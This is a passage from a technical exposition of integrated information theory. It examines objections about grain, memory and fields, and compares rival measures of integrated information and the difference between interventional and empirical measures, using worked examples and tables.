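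If an analyst divides the voltage into a finite number of bins, k, a single unit that always stays in its present bin has log₂ k ibits of φ_s under the 2023 formula, which is 1 ibit for two bins, 10 for 1,024 and about 20 for a million. If the analyst must choose the grain with the highest value, and finer bins always raise that value, no grain qualifies. Barrett and Mediano said in 2019 that a proof was needed that the values stay bounded, and in 2026 Barrett and colleagues still considered this uncertain.

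The two-state rule blocks this way of reaching an infinite φ_s. Marshall and colleagues defend the rule partly by arguing that unlimited states would allow unlimited causal power to be hidden inside one unit. Under the rule, a voltage must be a feature of many two-state units, and φ_s has a finite ceiling only if there are finitely many of them. The objection therefore depends on whether matter consists of such units, which is a question about physics.

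The third problem is memory. Barrett and Mediano illustrate it with a random walk, in which a number S goes up or down by 1 at every tick with equal probability. Let X be on whenever S is above a certain threshold. If X has just come on, S is one step above the threshold, so X stays on with probability ½. If X has been on for exactly two ticks, S must be two steps above the threshold, so X will certainly stay on. If X has been on for exactly three ticks, it stays on with probability ¾. X's next state depends on its history, so no single probability describes how often "on" follows "on".

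Averaging over the positions of S might seem to supply one. X can turn off only when S is just above the threshold. If S is equally likely to be at any of the m positions above it, X stays on with probability 1 − 1/(2m). If S can also be at any of m positions on the other side, X stays off with the same probability, and the formulas for a self-copying unit give the following values:

| Positions on each side (m) | Probability that X keeps its state | φ_s of X, 2023 definition | φ_s of X, revised definition |
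|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The value depends heavily on m, and no choice of m is correct because the walk is unbounded. As m goes to infinity, the probability approaches 1, which would mean that X never changes, even though such a walk is certain to cross the threshold repeatedly.

Barrett and Mediano consider a possible fix, in which the analyst includes a long stretch of past states, treats them all as independent and equally likely, and checks whether the result settles as the stretch gets longer. The method fails for systems that are not *ergodic*, such as the random walk. Roughly, a system is not ergodic if its long-run statistics depend on where it started or never settle.

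Barrett and colleagues still raise the objection against IIT 4.0, pointing out that even the currents through channels in a neuron's membrane show memory.

But their claim that one grain with memory leaves the result undefined seems too strong for the method in *Intrinsic units*. There, the analyst calculates a macro unit's TPM from the micro TPM by imposing every micro history that counts as a given macro state, with equal weight, and doesn't have to observe the macro unit. This always yields a number if the micro TPM is finite and has no memory. If the walk had ten positions on each side of the threshold, for instance, X would keep its state with probability 0.95. That number wouldn't describe how X behaves after any particular history, but IIT uses the TPM to measure what happens under intervention, not to predict X from past observations.

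Barrett and colleagues also write that nobody has investigated how to search over grains. This is fair for real matter, but Marshall and colleagues have set out a procedure and applied it to small models.

The method still needs a finest level without memory. If fundamental physics has no such level, or has one with infinitely many states, the macro TPMs are undefined as well. IIT 4.0 therefore resolves the memory objection for systems built from finitely many discrete units, which excludes Barrett and Mediano's unlimited walk.

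### Trajectories, quantum systems and fields

Johannes Kleiner and Sean Tull suggested in 2021 that the analysis could use entire future *trajectories*, the sequences of states a system goes through, instead of only the next state. Barrett and colleagues reply that this doesn't solve the problem of memory. To test a partition, the analyst has to calculate what one part will do without information about the present state of another. Giving the second part a random present state isn't enough if the first part's future also depends on what happened earlier. In the random walk, making X on or off at random doesn't determine how long it has been in that state, and its whole future trajectory depends on that duration.

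Quantum systems raise a problem for the independence condition. In classical physics, if two units' next states remain correlated once the present state is fixed, the analyst has left something out or chosen too long a time step. But two entangled particles can give correlated results even when the quantum description is complete. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that a complete quantum model may not satisfy the condition, and cite *Measuring the integrated information of a quantum mechanism* (2023), by Albantakis, Robert Prentner and Ian Durham, for an extension. Measuring one mechanism is only part of calculating a physical system's φ_s, which also requires comparing candidates and grains.

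Barrett and his colleagues propose a more radical change, rewriting IIT as a formula that assigns an experience directly to the shape of a field at one moment. Their reason is that the most successful theories in fundamental physics describe continuous fields that evolve in continuous time. They accept that space and time might be discrete at the very small scale where quantum gravity matters, but field theories describe everything that physicists can currently observe. They favour the electromagnetic field because it can form complex patterns, which neurons would make possible in the brain.

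A formula of this kind would need no TPM and no probabilities for past or future states, so neither memory nor the missing uniform distribution would matter. It would also remove the need to search over grains. But it would give up much of what IIT currently measures. For example, the copy pair in state 11 and two separate self-copying units in state 11 differ only in their wiring. Under IIT 4.0's 2023 definition, the first is one conscious entity and the second is two. A field formula could distinguish them only if the wiring affected the field at that moment.

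The field approach would still need a distance. Barrett and Mediano think that any such formula must define where one system ends and another begins, and that this requires an observer-independent way to measure differences between configurations. They consider this harder to solve than the problems of memory and continuous states.

Barrett and Mediano also mention an approach that keeps discrete grains, *Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy*, which measures how quickly a system generates new information. It is defined as the least upper bound over all ways of dividing the system's states into bins, and for ergodic systems this bound exists even when the states are continuous. So a quantity can be well defined even though its definition ranges over infinitely many grains. But Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy doesn't measure integration, and they only suggest that related quantities might help to build a measure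 that does. Covering systems like the random walk would also require extending it beyond ergodic systems, perhaps with generalised entropies that Stefan Thurner and Rudolf Hanel proposed in 2012.

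## The rival measures and their formulas

Nobody has a complete TPM for a brain, so several research groups have designed measures of integrated information that need only the joint probabilities of a system's past and present states. An analyst can estimate these probabilities by counting how often each state occurs. Nearly all of these measures compare the real system with a disconnected version of it. They differ in how they define the disconnected version and how they quantify its difference from the real system.

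In the formulas below, A and B are the past values of two parts, A′ and B′ are their present values, and X and X′ are the past and present states of the whole system. H(A) is the *entropy* of A, the uncertainty about its value, which is 1 bit for a fair coin. H(A | A′) is the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows A′. The mutual information I(A; A′) equals H(A) − H(A | A′).

The copy pair is again the test case, now with all four past states equally likely. As before, its present state determines its whole past state, but neither unit's present value gives any information about that unit's own past, so I(X; X′) = 2 bits and I(A; A′) = I(B; B′) = 0.

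### Two measures from the IIT 2.0 formula

In 2011 Adam Barrett and Anil Seth adapted the IIT 2.0 formula to recorded data. Averaging that formula over all present states gives a result that one can write in two ways:

I(X; X′) − I(A; A′) − I(B; B′)

H(A | A′) + H(B | B′) − H(X | X′)

The expressions are equal if all past states are equally likely, as IIT 2.0 assumes. Barrett and Seth replaced this assumption with the probabilities found in the data. The expressions then differ by I(A; B), the correlation between the parts at a single moment, so each became a separate measure.

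The expression with mutual information is *whole-minus-sum* integrated information. It compares the system with a disconnected version, in which each part predicts only its own future, by subtracting the parts' information from the whole's. For the copy pair this gives 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 bits. The result never exceeds I(X; X′), but it can be negative. Tegmark gives the example of two separate units that never change and always agree. The whole carries 1 bit from past to present, and each part carries that same bit, so the formula subtracts it twice and gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

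Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, suggest reading the value as "net synergy", so that a negative number means the parts mostly repeat one another. A positive value means the whole predicts more than its parts do separately, but a negative value doesn't rule out integration, because the repetition may be hiding some. This reading explains the sign but makes the number unsuitable as an amount of consciousness, which can't be negative.

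The expression with entropies is *stochastic interaction*, which the mathematician Nihat Ay introduced in 2001 in work unrelated to IIT. In its disconnected version, each part's next state depends only on that part's previous state, and the parts share no noise. The gap is the relative entropy between the real system and this version, so it is never negative. The copy pair scores 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits, and the two unchanging units score 0.

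Stochastic interaction has the opposite defect, because it can exceed the information in the whole. In the earlier example, two units copy the same coin, which is tossed at every tick. Their present state is independent of their past state, so I(X; X′) = 0, but the formula gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If two unconnected units with continuous values receive normally distributed noise with a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives about 1.2 bits, and this value grows without bound as the correlation approaches 1.

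Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants to measure. Tegmark notes that nothing flows between the two units, which counts against calling them integrated, but that shared information flowing into both does link them. Under IIT 4.0 it would be a defect, since neither unit affects the other.

Both measures have explicit formulas for discrete and normally distributed (Gaussian) data, and both can be estimated from other continuous data. Mediano and colleagues list stochastic interaction as the only one of their six measures that changes when someone rescales the variables. That looks like a mistake, because stochastic interaction equals whole-minus-sum plus a mutual information in their own equations, and rescaling changes neither term.

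### Decoding with the wrong model

Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective*, proposed that a measure of integrated information should never be negative and should never exceed I(X; X′), the information the whole system carries from past to present. Whole-minus-sum violates the first requirement, and stochastic interaction violates the second.

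Their own measure, Φ* ("phi star"), treats the problem as one of guessing. Suppose someone sees the present state and tries to work out the past state. With a correct model of the system, the guesser can extract I(X; X′) bits. Now suppose the guesser uses a disconnected model, q, that ignores all influence between the parts:

q(X′ | X) = p(A′ | A) × p(B′ | B)

The guesser can then extract a smaller amount, I*, and the measure is the loss:

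Φ* = I(X; X′) − I*

To find I*, one maximises the following expression over a single number, β (beta), which controls how much confidence the guesser places in the model:

−Σ p(x′) log₂ [Σ p(x) q(x′ | x)^β] + Σ p(x, x′) log₂ [q(x′ | x)^β]

In the left-hand term, the outer sum runs over present states and the inner sum over past states. For the copy pair, the disconnected model assigns a probability of ¼ to every next state, whatever the past. The two terms therefore cancel for every β, so I* = 0 and Φ* = 2 bits. Oizumi and colleagues prove that Φ* equals the averaged IIT 2.0 value whenever all past states are equally likely. That is why whole-minus-sum, stochastic interaction and Φ* agree on the copy pair.

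The two unchanging units carry the same bit, so ignoring either one does not make the guess worse, and Φ* = 0. Φ* is also 0 for the units that copy a coin, because their state gives no information to guess from.

β is easy to find because the expression has a single peak, but the sums are harder to compute because the number of states doubles with each added binary unit. A formula for Gaussian data avoids this problem, although Mediano and colleagues found that the published version was wrong and derived a corrected one. They know of no method for other continuous data. Tegmark notes that q isn't obviously the best disconnected model for this purpose. If some other model let the guesser extract more, Φ* would overstate what the connections contribute.

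### Leaving the outputs correlated

The disconnected models so far all assume that, given the past, the parts' present values are independent. In 2015 Masafumi Oizumi, Naotsugu Tsuchiya and Shun-ichi Amari dropped this assumption in *geometric integrated information*, Φ_G. Their disconnected system can be any distribution q in which each part's present value depends only on its own past:

q(A′ | A, B) = q(A′ | A) and q(B′ | A, B) = q(B′ | B)

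These conditions apply to A′ and B′ separately and allow the two to be correlated. Φ_G is the relative entropy from the real system to the closest q that satisfies them.

The allowance halves the copy pair's value. Suppose the two units of a disconnected pair share a coin toss, and both keep their values on heads and flip them on tails. A's next value then depends only on A and the coin, and B's only on B and the coin, as the conditions require. From 00 or 11, the real copy pair stays the same, which matches heads. From 01 or 10, it swaps its values, which is the same as flipping both and so matches tails. The disconnected pair therefore gives the correct next state half the time from every starting state, and the relative entropy is log₂ (1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit.

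No permitted model does better. Let u be the probability that A comes on after being off, and v the probability that it stays on after being on. A should come on after 01 and stay off after 00, so the model's probabilities of the correct next states are at most u and 1 − u. After 11 and 10, the corresponding probabilities are at most v and 1 − v. Neither u(1 − u) nor v(1 − v) can exceed ¼, so the product of all four probabilities is at most 1/16. The average loss is therefore at least ¼ × log₂ 16 = 1 bit. Changing the probabilities of the past states would only add to the loss, so Φ_G = 1 bit.

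Φ_G is never negative and never exceeds I(X; X′). It is zero for the units that copy a coin, because the model can reproduce their agreement. It is harder to calculate than the measures above because there is no general formula for discrete systems. A program has to search numerically for the closest model, although the search has only one minimum.

The shared coin also reveals a weakness in Φ_G. In the real copy pair, the units agree or disagree only because each copies the other, but Φ_G attributes part of this direct influence to a common cause that doesn't exist.

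### An explicit common cause

Langer and Ay (2020), in *Complexity as Causal Information Integration*, object that the correlations Φ_G permits have no clear causal meaning. In the usual theory of causation, one should be able to draw a diagram of arrows for any disconnected system, and they show that the conditions defining Φ_G don't in general correspond to one. (They write Φ_CIS for this measure and use the symbol Φ_G for another, which gives the copy pair 2 bits instead of 1.)

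They add the common cause as a hidden variable, W, which influences the units' present values but is independent of their past:

q(x, x′) = q(x) × Σ q(w) q(A′ | A, w) q(B′ | B, w)

where the sum runs over the values of W. Their measure, *causal information integration* or Φ_CII, is the relative entropy from the real system to the closest model of this form. The shared coin is such a W, so the copy pair's value is at most 1 bit. Every model with a hidden cause also satisfies the conditions for Φ_G, so the value can't be lower than 1 bit either.

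In general, Φ_CII lies between Φ_G and stochastic interaction and never exceeds I(X; X′). Langer and Ay conjecture that Φ_CII is sometimes strictly larger than Φ_G. As evidence, they generated 500 random distributions in which one unit's present value directly affects the other's present value. These count as disconnected under Φ_G, but a search from 50 random starting points for each distribution found no matching hidden-cause model, though this doesn't prove that none exists.

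Langer and Ay acknowledge that Φ_CII has the same weakness as Φ_G when there is no outside influence. If the outside influences are known, they would include those influences in the model and cut only the connections between units. They call the result the "ultimate measure" of integrated information. It equals stochastic interaction when there are no outside influences, so by their standard the copy pair's true value is 2 bits, twice its Φ_CII.

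Nihat Ay, Maxinder Kanwal and Joshua Grochow questioned whether I(X; X′) should be an upper bound on integrated information, because they found a system without outside influences for which cutting only the connections between units gives a value greater than I(X; X′). Langer and Ay later kept the bound for systems whose surroundings are unknown, because it guarantees a value of zero when the past and present are unrelated. An analyst who wants both this guarantee and the full strength of every connection needs to know what lies outside the system.

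To calculate Φ_CII, a program alternates between estimating the hidden variable W and refitting the disconnected model. Each step can only bring the two closer, but the program may stop at a local minimum. It does so immediately if W starts out independent of the units, and then returns the stochastic interaction, which for the copy pair would be 2 bits instead of 1. In one two-unit example, Langer and Ay used 100 random starts and up to 92 values for W. More units may require more values, since reproducing every possible correlation among n binary outputs can take 2ⁿ⁻¹.

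### Synergy, redundancy and transfer

*Integrated synergy*, written ψ (psi), comes from a 2014 paper by Virgil Griffith. Each part may now predict the future of the whole system, not just its own. The measure counts only what remains:

ψ = I(X; X′) − I∪(A, B; X′)

Here I∪ is the "union information", everything about X′ that someone could learn from A or B without combining them. Suppose both units next take the value "on" exactly when A and B differ. Neither A nor B alone gives any information about X′, but together they determine it, so I(X; X′) = 1, I∪ = 0 and ψ = 1 bit.

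The difficulty is calculating I∪. The information that two sources, A and B, carry about a target can be divided into four amounts: what only A provides, what only B provides, what both provide (*redundancy*), and what only the combination provides (*synergy*). Standard information theory gives three equations for these four unknowns, so solving them requires adding a definition of redundancy, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

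The copy pair shows how much ψ depends on the definition of I∪. Griffith and Christof Koch define I∪ as the least information carried by any joint distribution that preserves each part's relationship to the future. In the copy pair, A determines B′ and B determines A′. Only the real distribution preserves both relationships, so I∪ = 2 bits and ψ = 0. For Gaussian systems, Mediano and colleagues use a simpler rule that sets I∪ to the information from the most informative part. Applied to the copy pair, this rule gives I∪ = 1 bit and ψ = 1 bit. It treats A and B as redundant because each provides 1 bit, although they provide different bits. Griffith and Koch's rule is more sensible here, but it gives zero integration for a pair in which all the influence runs between the parts.

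Under either rule, ψ lies between 0 and I(X; X′), inclusive. The simpler rule requires computing only a few mutual informations, while Griffith and Koch's requires a search over distributions.

Redundancy also explains why whole-minus-sum can be negative, and Pedro Mediano, Fernando Rosas and others used this to repair it in 2019. If both parts carry the same information and both keep it, the formula subtracts that information once for each part. Their corrected measure adds it back once:

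Φ_R = I(X; X′) − I(A; A′) − I(B; B′) + R

R is the information that both parts hold in the past and both still hold in the present. A common rule sets it to the smallest of I(A; A′), I(A; B′), I(B; A′) and I(B; B′). For the two unchanging units R = 1, so Φ_R = −1 + 1 = 0. For the copy pair R = 0, so Φ_R = 2 bits. The correction adds little computation, but R has the same problem as ψ, since its value can change with the definition of redundancy. Φ_R is guaranteed to be non-negative only if the definition makes all the remaining components non-negative.

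*Causal density* is the average *transfer entropy* over all ordered pairs of units, rather than a comparison of the whole with its parts. Transfer entropy is the extra information that one unit's past gives about another's present when the past of every unit except the first is already known. Causal density developed from a test for whether one series of data helps to predict another, which the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. In the copy pair, A gives 1 bit about B′ that B doesn't, and B gives 1 bit about A′ that A doesn't, so the average is 1 bit.

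Causal density lies between 0 and I(X; X′), has explicit formulas, and can be estimated from most kinds of data with standard software. But because it is an average over ordered pairs of units, it depends on the size of the system. In a ring of n perfect copiers with all states equally likely, only n of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs transfer information, 1 bit each, so causal density is 1/(n − 1). It falls from 1 bit for two units to 0.11 for ten, whereas whole-minus-sum stays at 2 bits for any cut into two arcs. Causal density can also miss real influences. If A and B always agree and C copies A, then A adds nothing to what B already provides about C, so the transfer from A to C counts as 0.

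The following table applies all eight measures to the three pairs of units:

| Measure | Copy pair | Two unchanging units that agree | Two units that copy one coin | Calculation for discrete data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | 2 | −1 | 0 | Formula |
| Stochastic interaction | 2 | 0 | 1 | Formula |
| Φ* | 2 | 0 | 0 | Search over one number |
| Φ_G | 1 | 0 | 0 | Numerical search over models |
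| Φ_CII | 1 | 0 | 0 | Repeated search, with local minima |
| ψ | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | Depends on the redundancy rule |
| Φ_R | 2 | 0 | 0 | Formula, with the common rule |
| Causal density | 1 | 0 | 0 | Formula |

Six of the eight measures pass both tests that the original two failed, but they give different values for the copy pair. Requiring a measure to lie between 0 and I(X; X′) therefore rules out some bad candidates but doesn't identify a correct one.

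### Which division, and at what cost

A pair of units can be divided in only one way, but larger systems can be divided in several, so a measure must also specify which division to use. In a system of two copy pairs, unit 1 swaps values with unit 3, and unit 2 with unit 4. Separating units 1 and 2 from units 3 and 4 cuts every connection and gives a stochastic interaction of 4 bits, while separating the two pairs from each other cuts none and gives 0. Tegmark uses this example to show that we can learn little about the whole system from a large value for one division.

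Only some of the published measures use the weakest division. According to Mediano and colleagues, whole-minus-sum and stochastic interaction use it after a normalisation, and ψ uses it without one, while Φ*, Φ_G and causal density separate all the units at once. Separating all the units would give the two unrelated copy pairs a Φ* of 4 bits, although the system consists of two independent parts. Oizumi and colleagues leave the choice of division open and doubt that any principle settles which normalisation is best.

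Mediano and colleagues avoid normalisation by considering only divisions into two equal halves. The number of these grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ, though they state that it grows as n². Eight units have 35 such divisions, and forty have about 69 billion. This restriction therefore makes values easier to compare but hardly helps with large systems.

The number of probabilities also grows exponentially with the number of units. A table of past and present states for n binary units has 4ⁿ entries, or about a million for ten units and a trillion for twenty. If the data are Gaussian, a table of correlations with (2n)² entries is enough, or 1,600 for twenty units. Researchers can apply these measures to large recordings mainly because they assume the data are Gaussian, which isn't always true.

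### Tegmark's taxonomy

The physicist Max Tegmark tried to list the possible measures systematically instead of inventing another. His scheme approximates a system's dynamics by two parts that ignore each other, and then compares the approximation with the original. A designer makes four choices:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| How to disconnect the parts (*factorisation*) | Replace the other part's input with uniform noise; replace it with noise that follows the input's observed distribution; use the best approximation for an unknown state, for a known state, or on average over states | 5 |
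| Which probabilities to compare | Both moments together; the future of the whole; the future of one part; the past of one part | 4 |
| What to assume about the current state | Unknown; unknown, with no correlation between the parts; known | 3 |
| How to measure the difference | Relative entropy; the sum of absolute differences; straight-line distance; the angle between the distributions' square roots; Shannon–Jensen distance; earth mover's distance; the loss from mismatched decoding | 7 |

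The middle two rows give 12 pairs of distributions to compare, so the scheme contains 5 × 12 × 7 = 420 combinations. Most are always zero, undefined or the same as another combination. For example, the best approximation for an unknown state is identical to the best one on average.

Tegmark mostly uses relative entropy, because it is the only one of the seven distances for which he could find a formula for the best approximation. When he compares both moments together for an unknown state, he gets Ay's measure, stochastic interaction, if the system's statistics don't change over time. This measure is therefore the distance to the best model in which neither part affects the other or shares noise with it. The final list has 21 formulas, including three that Tegmark made by combining others and whole-minus-sum, which falls outside the scheme.

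He then compares them against a set of desirable properties. Four are widely accepted:

- The value is never negative.
- It stays finite even for systems with infinitely many states.
- It isn't automatically zero for deterministic systems.
- It is zero for systems whose parts don't affect each other.

Only some researchers want four more properties. The value should be zero when information flows only into a part, and also when it flows only out of one. The value should depend on the current state, and the measure should use a distance that is the same in both directions. Tegmark also rates how easy each measure is to interpret and calculate.

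These tests rule out several measures. Whole-minus-sum can be negative. The plain mutual information between two parts' histories can be positive even when the parts don't affect each other. The best approximation for a known state gives zero for every deterministic system, including the copy pair, because nothing is left to predict once the state is known. Some of the noising measures are tiny in practice because they compare averages that the best approximation would reproduce perfectly, so they reflect only how much worse noising is than that approximation.

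Nine candidates remain. Six of them consider only the future or only the past of one part, so each is zero for only one direction of flow. Tegmark pairs each future measure with its past counterpart and takes the smaller value, as IIT 3.0 does, which turns the six into three. With the IIT 3.0 measure itself, his shortlist has seven members:

| Measure | How it disconnects the system | Copy pair, all states equally likely |
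|---|---|---|
| φ^M | Best approximation, state unknown | 2 |
| φ^M for a known state | Best approximation on average | 2 |
| φ^MD (equivalent to Φ*) | Mismatched decoding | 2 |
| φ^3.0 | IIT 3.0's cuts | 1 |
| φ^2.5 | Uniform noise | 0 |
| φ^2.5′ | Noise that follows the observed distribution | 0 |
| φ^2.5″ | Best approximation on average | 1 |

The two zeros follow from Tegmark's printed formulas, which treat one part's state as known and the other's as unknown. When all states are equally likely, the unknown part is already as random as noise, so noising it changes nothing. In his text, however, he reports a φ^2.5 of log₂ n for two subsystems that swap states, where n is the number of states each can have. This would be 1 bit for the copy pair, but getting that value requires knowing the state of both parts. He also calls the half of φ^2.5 that concerns the past "precisely the IIT2.0 measure",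 but the 2008 formula compares the pasts of both parts and gives 2 bits.

Requiring the value to be zero for one-way flow, as IIT does, would eliminate the three measures that give 2 bits. Some of the other four give 0 and the rest give 1, so adding this requirement still wouldn't settle whether the copy pair is integrated.

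## Measures from observation and measures from intervention

The copy pair scored 2 bits on four of the rival measures, but only on the assumption that all four past states were equally likely. A single copy pair left alone never produces that distribution, because it either stays in one state forever or alternates between 01 and 10. Its score therefore depends on whether the analyst observes the states it visits on its own or intervenes to put it in each possible state.

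An *interventional* measure sets the system's units to each possible state, gives every state equal weight and records what follows. An *empirical* measure uses the states the system visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Mediano and colleagues call the two families "causal" and "empirical". IIT's measures from version 2.0 onwards are interventional, while the rival measures are empirical when researchers apply them to recordings.

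### Setting a unit and seeing it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation for this difference. P(y | x) is the probability of y given that someone sees x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y given that someone makes x happen, by overriding whatever normally determines that variable and leaving everything else alone. Suppose two units, A and B, copy the same fair coin. When A is on, B is on too, so P(B on | A on) = 1. But if an experimenter switches A on, B still follows the coin, so P(B on | do(A on)) = ½.

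*What Does ‘Information’ Mean in Integrated Information Theory?* quotes the 2014 paper on IIT 3.0, which held that information "must be evaluated by perturbing a set of elements in all possible ways". The 2014 paper didn't refer to Pearl, but Mayner and colleagues now define the transition probability matrix with his do-operator.

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, used the operator to build a measure of causal influence. For the influence of A on B's next value, B′, with B's present value held fixed, it is

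Σ p(b) Σ p(a | do(b)) Σ p(b′ | do(a), do(b)) · log₂ [p(b′ | do(a), do(b)) / p̄(b′ | do(b))]

where the sums run over b, a and b′, and p̄ is the average of p(b′ | do(a), do(b)) over the values of A, weighted by p(a | do(b)). The measure, called *information flow*, is zero if setting A never changes the probabilities for B′.

Information flow takes its weights, p(a | do(b)) and p(b), from the system's natural behaviour, so it combines the mechanism found by intervention with the frequency of each cause found by observation. *Consilience in Causation* calls the weights on possible settings an *intervention distribution* and argues that all the causal measures it considers need one. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) compares three options for this distribution: the observed frequencies, equal weights for all states, and local interventions such as flipping one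 unit.

### The copy pair left alone

If the pair starts in 00 or 11, it stays in that state. There is no uncertainty about its state to reduce, so every empirical measure is 0.

If the system starts in 01, it alternates between 01 and 10. Each state occurs half the time and determines the next, so the whole carries 1 bit from past to present. But A and B each flip at every step, so each also carries 1 bit about its own future. Whole-minus-sum is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. Stochastic interaction is 0 because neither the whole nor either part has any uncertainty about its next state given its present one. Φ* and Φ_G are also 0, since a disconnected model in which each unit inverts itself fits the observed data perfectly.

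To measure information flow from A to B′, the experimenter holds B at its present value and sets A to 0 or 1 with probability ½ each. B′ always takes A's value, so that value has probability 1 given the setting of A and ½ on average, and the flow is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Half of these settings produce the states 00 or 11, which the alternating pair never reaches by itself.

| Measure (bits) | Left alone from 00 | Left alone from 01 | All four states imposed equally |
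|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Φ* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Φ_G | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Information flow from A to B | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mechanism is the same in every column, and both IIT 2.0 and the 2023 φ_s give the pair a value of 2 in all four states. Computing the empirical values also requires treating frequencies over time as probabilities. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, regard their whole-minus-sum measure as undefined for deterministic systems, because these systems have no probabilities unless a perturbation introduces them.

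### Two mechanisms, one record

Starting from 01, two unconnected units that each invert their own state alternate between 01 and 10, as the copy pair does. Ay and Polani use this comparison to show what observation can miss. Because the records are identical, any measure calculated from the record alone must give both pairs the same value. Information flow is 1 bit for the copiers and 0 for the inverters. When all states are imposed with equal probability, whole-minus-sum also distinguishes the pairs, giving 2 bits for the copiers and 0 for the inverters.

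Empirical measures can also perform badly when the record does contain the answer. Ay (2021), in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, describes a noisy system in which unit D tends to invert its own last value and unit C tends to take the opposite of D's last value. He compares transfer entropy, which counts only what D's past adds to C's own, with an alternative that ignores any information in C's past that C's mechanism doesn't use. His formulas give the following values for different levels of reliability:

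| Probability that each unit follows its rule | Transfer entropy from D to C, one step (bits) | Ay's causal measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

As D's control over C becomes perfect, transfer entropy falls to zero, because the two units almost always agree and C's past predicts C's next value nearly as well as D's past does. With control at 0.99, a long record would still include enough disagreements to show which unit C follows, so the problem is with the measure. At 1, the units never disagree, and only an intervention could reveal the mechanism.

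A defender of empirical measures can fairly reply that these problems come from incomplete records. A record that included 00 would distinguish the copiers from the inverters, because the copiers would stay at 00 and the inverters would go to 11. Hidden common causes are a harder problem, because more data about the same units doesn't reveal them. Langer and Ay's Φ_CII allows for them, but it also attributes some real influences between units to hidden causes.

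Observation also misses a system's unused capacities. For example, observing a pair that stays at 00 doesn't show that its connections would transmit a change if one occurred. This omission matters if consciousness is a capacity rather than an activity.

### From capacity to process

Barrett and Seth moved to empirical distributions partly so that their measures would cover continuous states and systems with memory, and partly because biologists can usually study a system only as it runs and can't restart it from every possible state.

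Barrett and Seth's other reason is that the empirical distribution represents what a system has done, whereas the uniform distribution represents what it could do. They connect the empirical version with William James's view of consciousness as a process. On that view, the level of consciousness would stay constant while the brain's statistics were stable and change when they changed. They consider this consistent with the difference in brain activity between wakefulness and absence seizures, when activity is more synchronised. They think their measure could account for some aspects of consciousness even if it isn't identical to consciousness.

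The empirical approach requires data from a period in which the statistics don't change. Mediano and colleagues note that the statistics may drift during a long recording, while a short one may miss some of the states that the system would eventually visit. They describe the empirical measures as measures of dynamics rather than mechanism, and warn against treating them as approximations of IIT's official ones.

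More data doesn't always make the estimate more reliable. Barrett and Seth simulated nine eight-unit networks with continuous values. In one network, two partitions had nearly equal normalised scores, 0.0213 and 0.0218, but their values before normalisation were 0.127 and 0.097. Six of ten simulated recordings with 3,000 data points gave estimates near the correct value, compared with four of ten with 10,000 points.

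### Why should every state count equally?

The objection to interventional measures is that the analyst imposes the uniform distribution from outside, even though IIT claims to describe a system from its own perspective. The choice affects the result considerably. In IIT 4.0, a severed input is on with probability ½. Suppose it were on with probability r instead. For the copy pair in 00, each severed connection would lower the probability of the correct next value from 1 to 1 − r, and under the 2023 definition

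φ_s = −2 log₂(1 − r)

This gives a φ_s of 0.30 ibits for r = 0.1, 2 for r = ½ and 6.64 for r = 0.9. The last value is well above the ceiling of 2 that Zaeemzadeh and Tononi proved for uniform noise. If r = 0, which matches what the units actually receive in this state, φ_s is 0.

Barrett and Mediano reject the 2014 definition of Φ, but they defend the uniform distribution as the only choice that doesn't depend on what an observer happens to know. An empirical distribution depends on when the recording starts and stops, and the system's statistics could change immediately afterwards. This is a good reason not to use observed frequencies in an observer-independent quantity, but it doesn't show that a system's own causal powers must involve equal weights.

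*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) instead derives the uniform distribution from a principle of maximum uncertainty about a system's path (its starting state and the states that follow). In a deterministic network, the starting state determines the rest of the path, so the path is most uncertain when every starting state is equally likely. In a noisy network, maximising uncertainty over one step would favour states with less predictable outcomes. A state followed by 1 bit of randomness would get twice the weight of a state whose successor is certain. The principle therefore supports equal weights only when all states are equally noisy. It also doesn't explain why a rule suited to someone who knows nothing about the starting state should determine how conscious the system is.

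The uniform distribution also depends on how one describes the states. If a voltage is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3 volts, the probability that it is below 2 is ½. If instead its square is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 9, that probability is ⅜. A distribution that is uniform over the voltage isn't uniform over its square, so setting limits on a continuous range isn't enough to make the uniform distribution unique.

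IIT tries to avoid this problem by starting with two-state micro units, but the problem returns when IIT groups them into macro units. *Intrinsic units* calculates a φ_s of 0.788 for the AND-like pair by giving "off" and "on" equal weight, although three of the four joint states count as "off". If the four joint states had equal weight instead, "off" would have probability ¾, and the same 2023 formula would give about 0.36. A defender can reply that a macro unit has only two states at its own grain, so those are the states to weight equally. This is consistent with IIT's treatment of macro units, but it means the uniform distribution changes with the grain.

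The remaining objection is practical. Oizumi and colleagues consider a complete TPM nearly impossible to estimate in a real neural system, because some states may not occur in a reasonable period of observation. Imposing each state experimentally would also be slow. Even if an experimenter could set forty binary neurons to a new state every 10 milliseconds, trying each state 100 times would take about 35,000 years.

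Defenders can correctly say that this limits measurement and not the definition. The task is also easier if the wiring is known and sparse. If each of the forty neurons had only ten inputs, all from within the group, the experimenter would need to test only 1,024 input combinations per neuron. The experimenter could set the neurons' states at random, which would test all of them at once and give each combination about 100 trials in 17 minutes. But cortical neurons typically have thousands of inputs, and nobody can set the states of large groups of neurons at will.

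### When the record is enough

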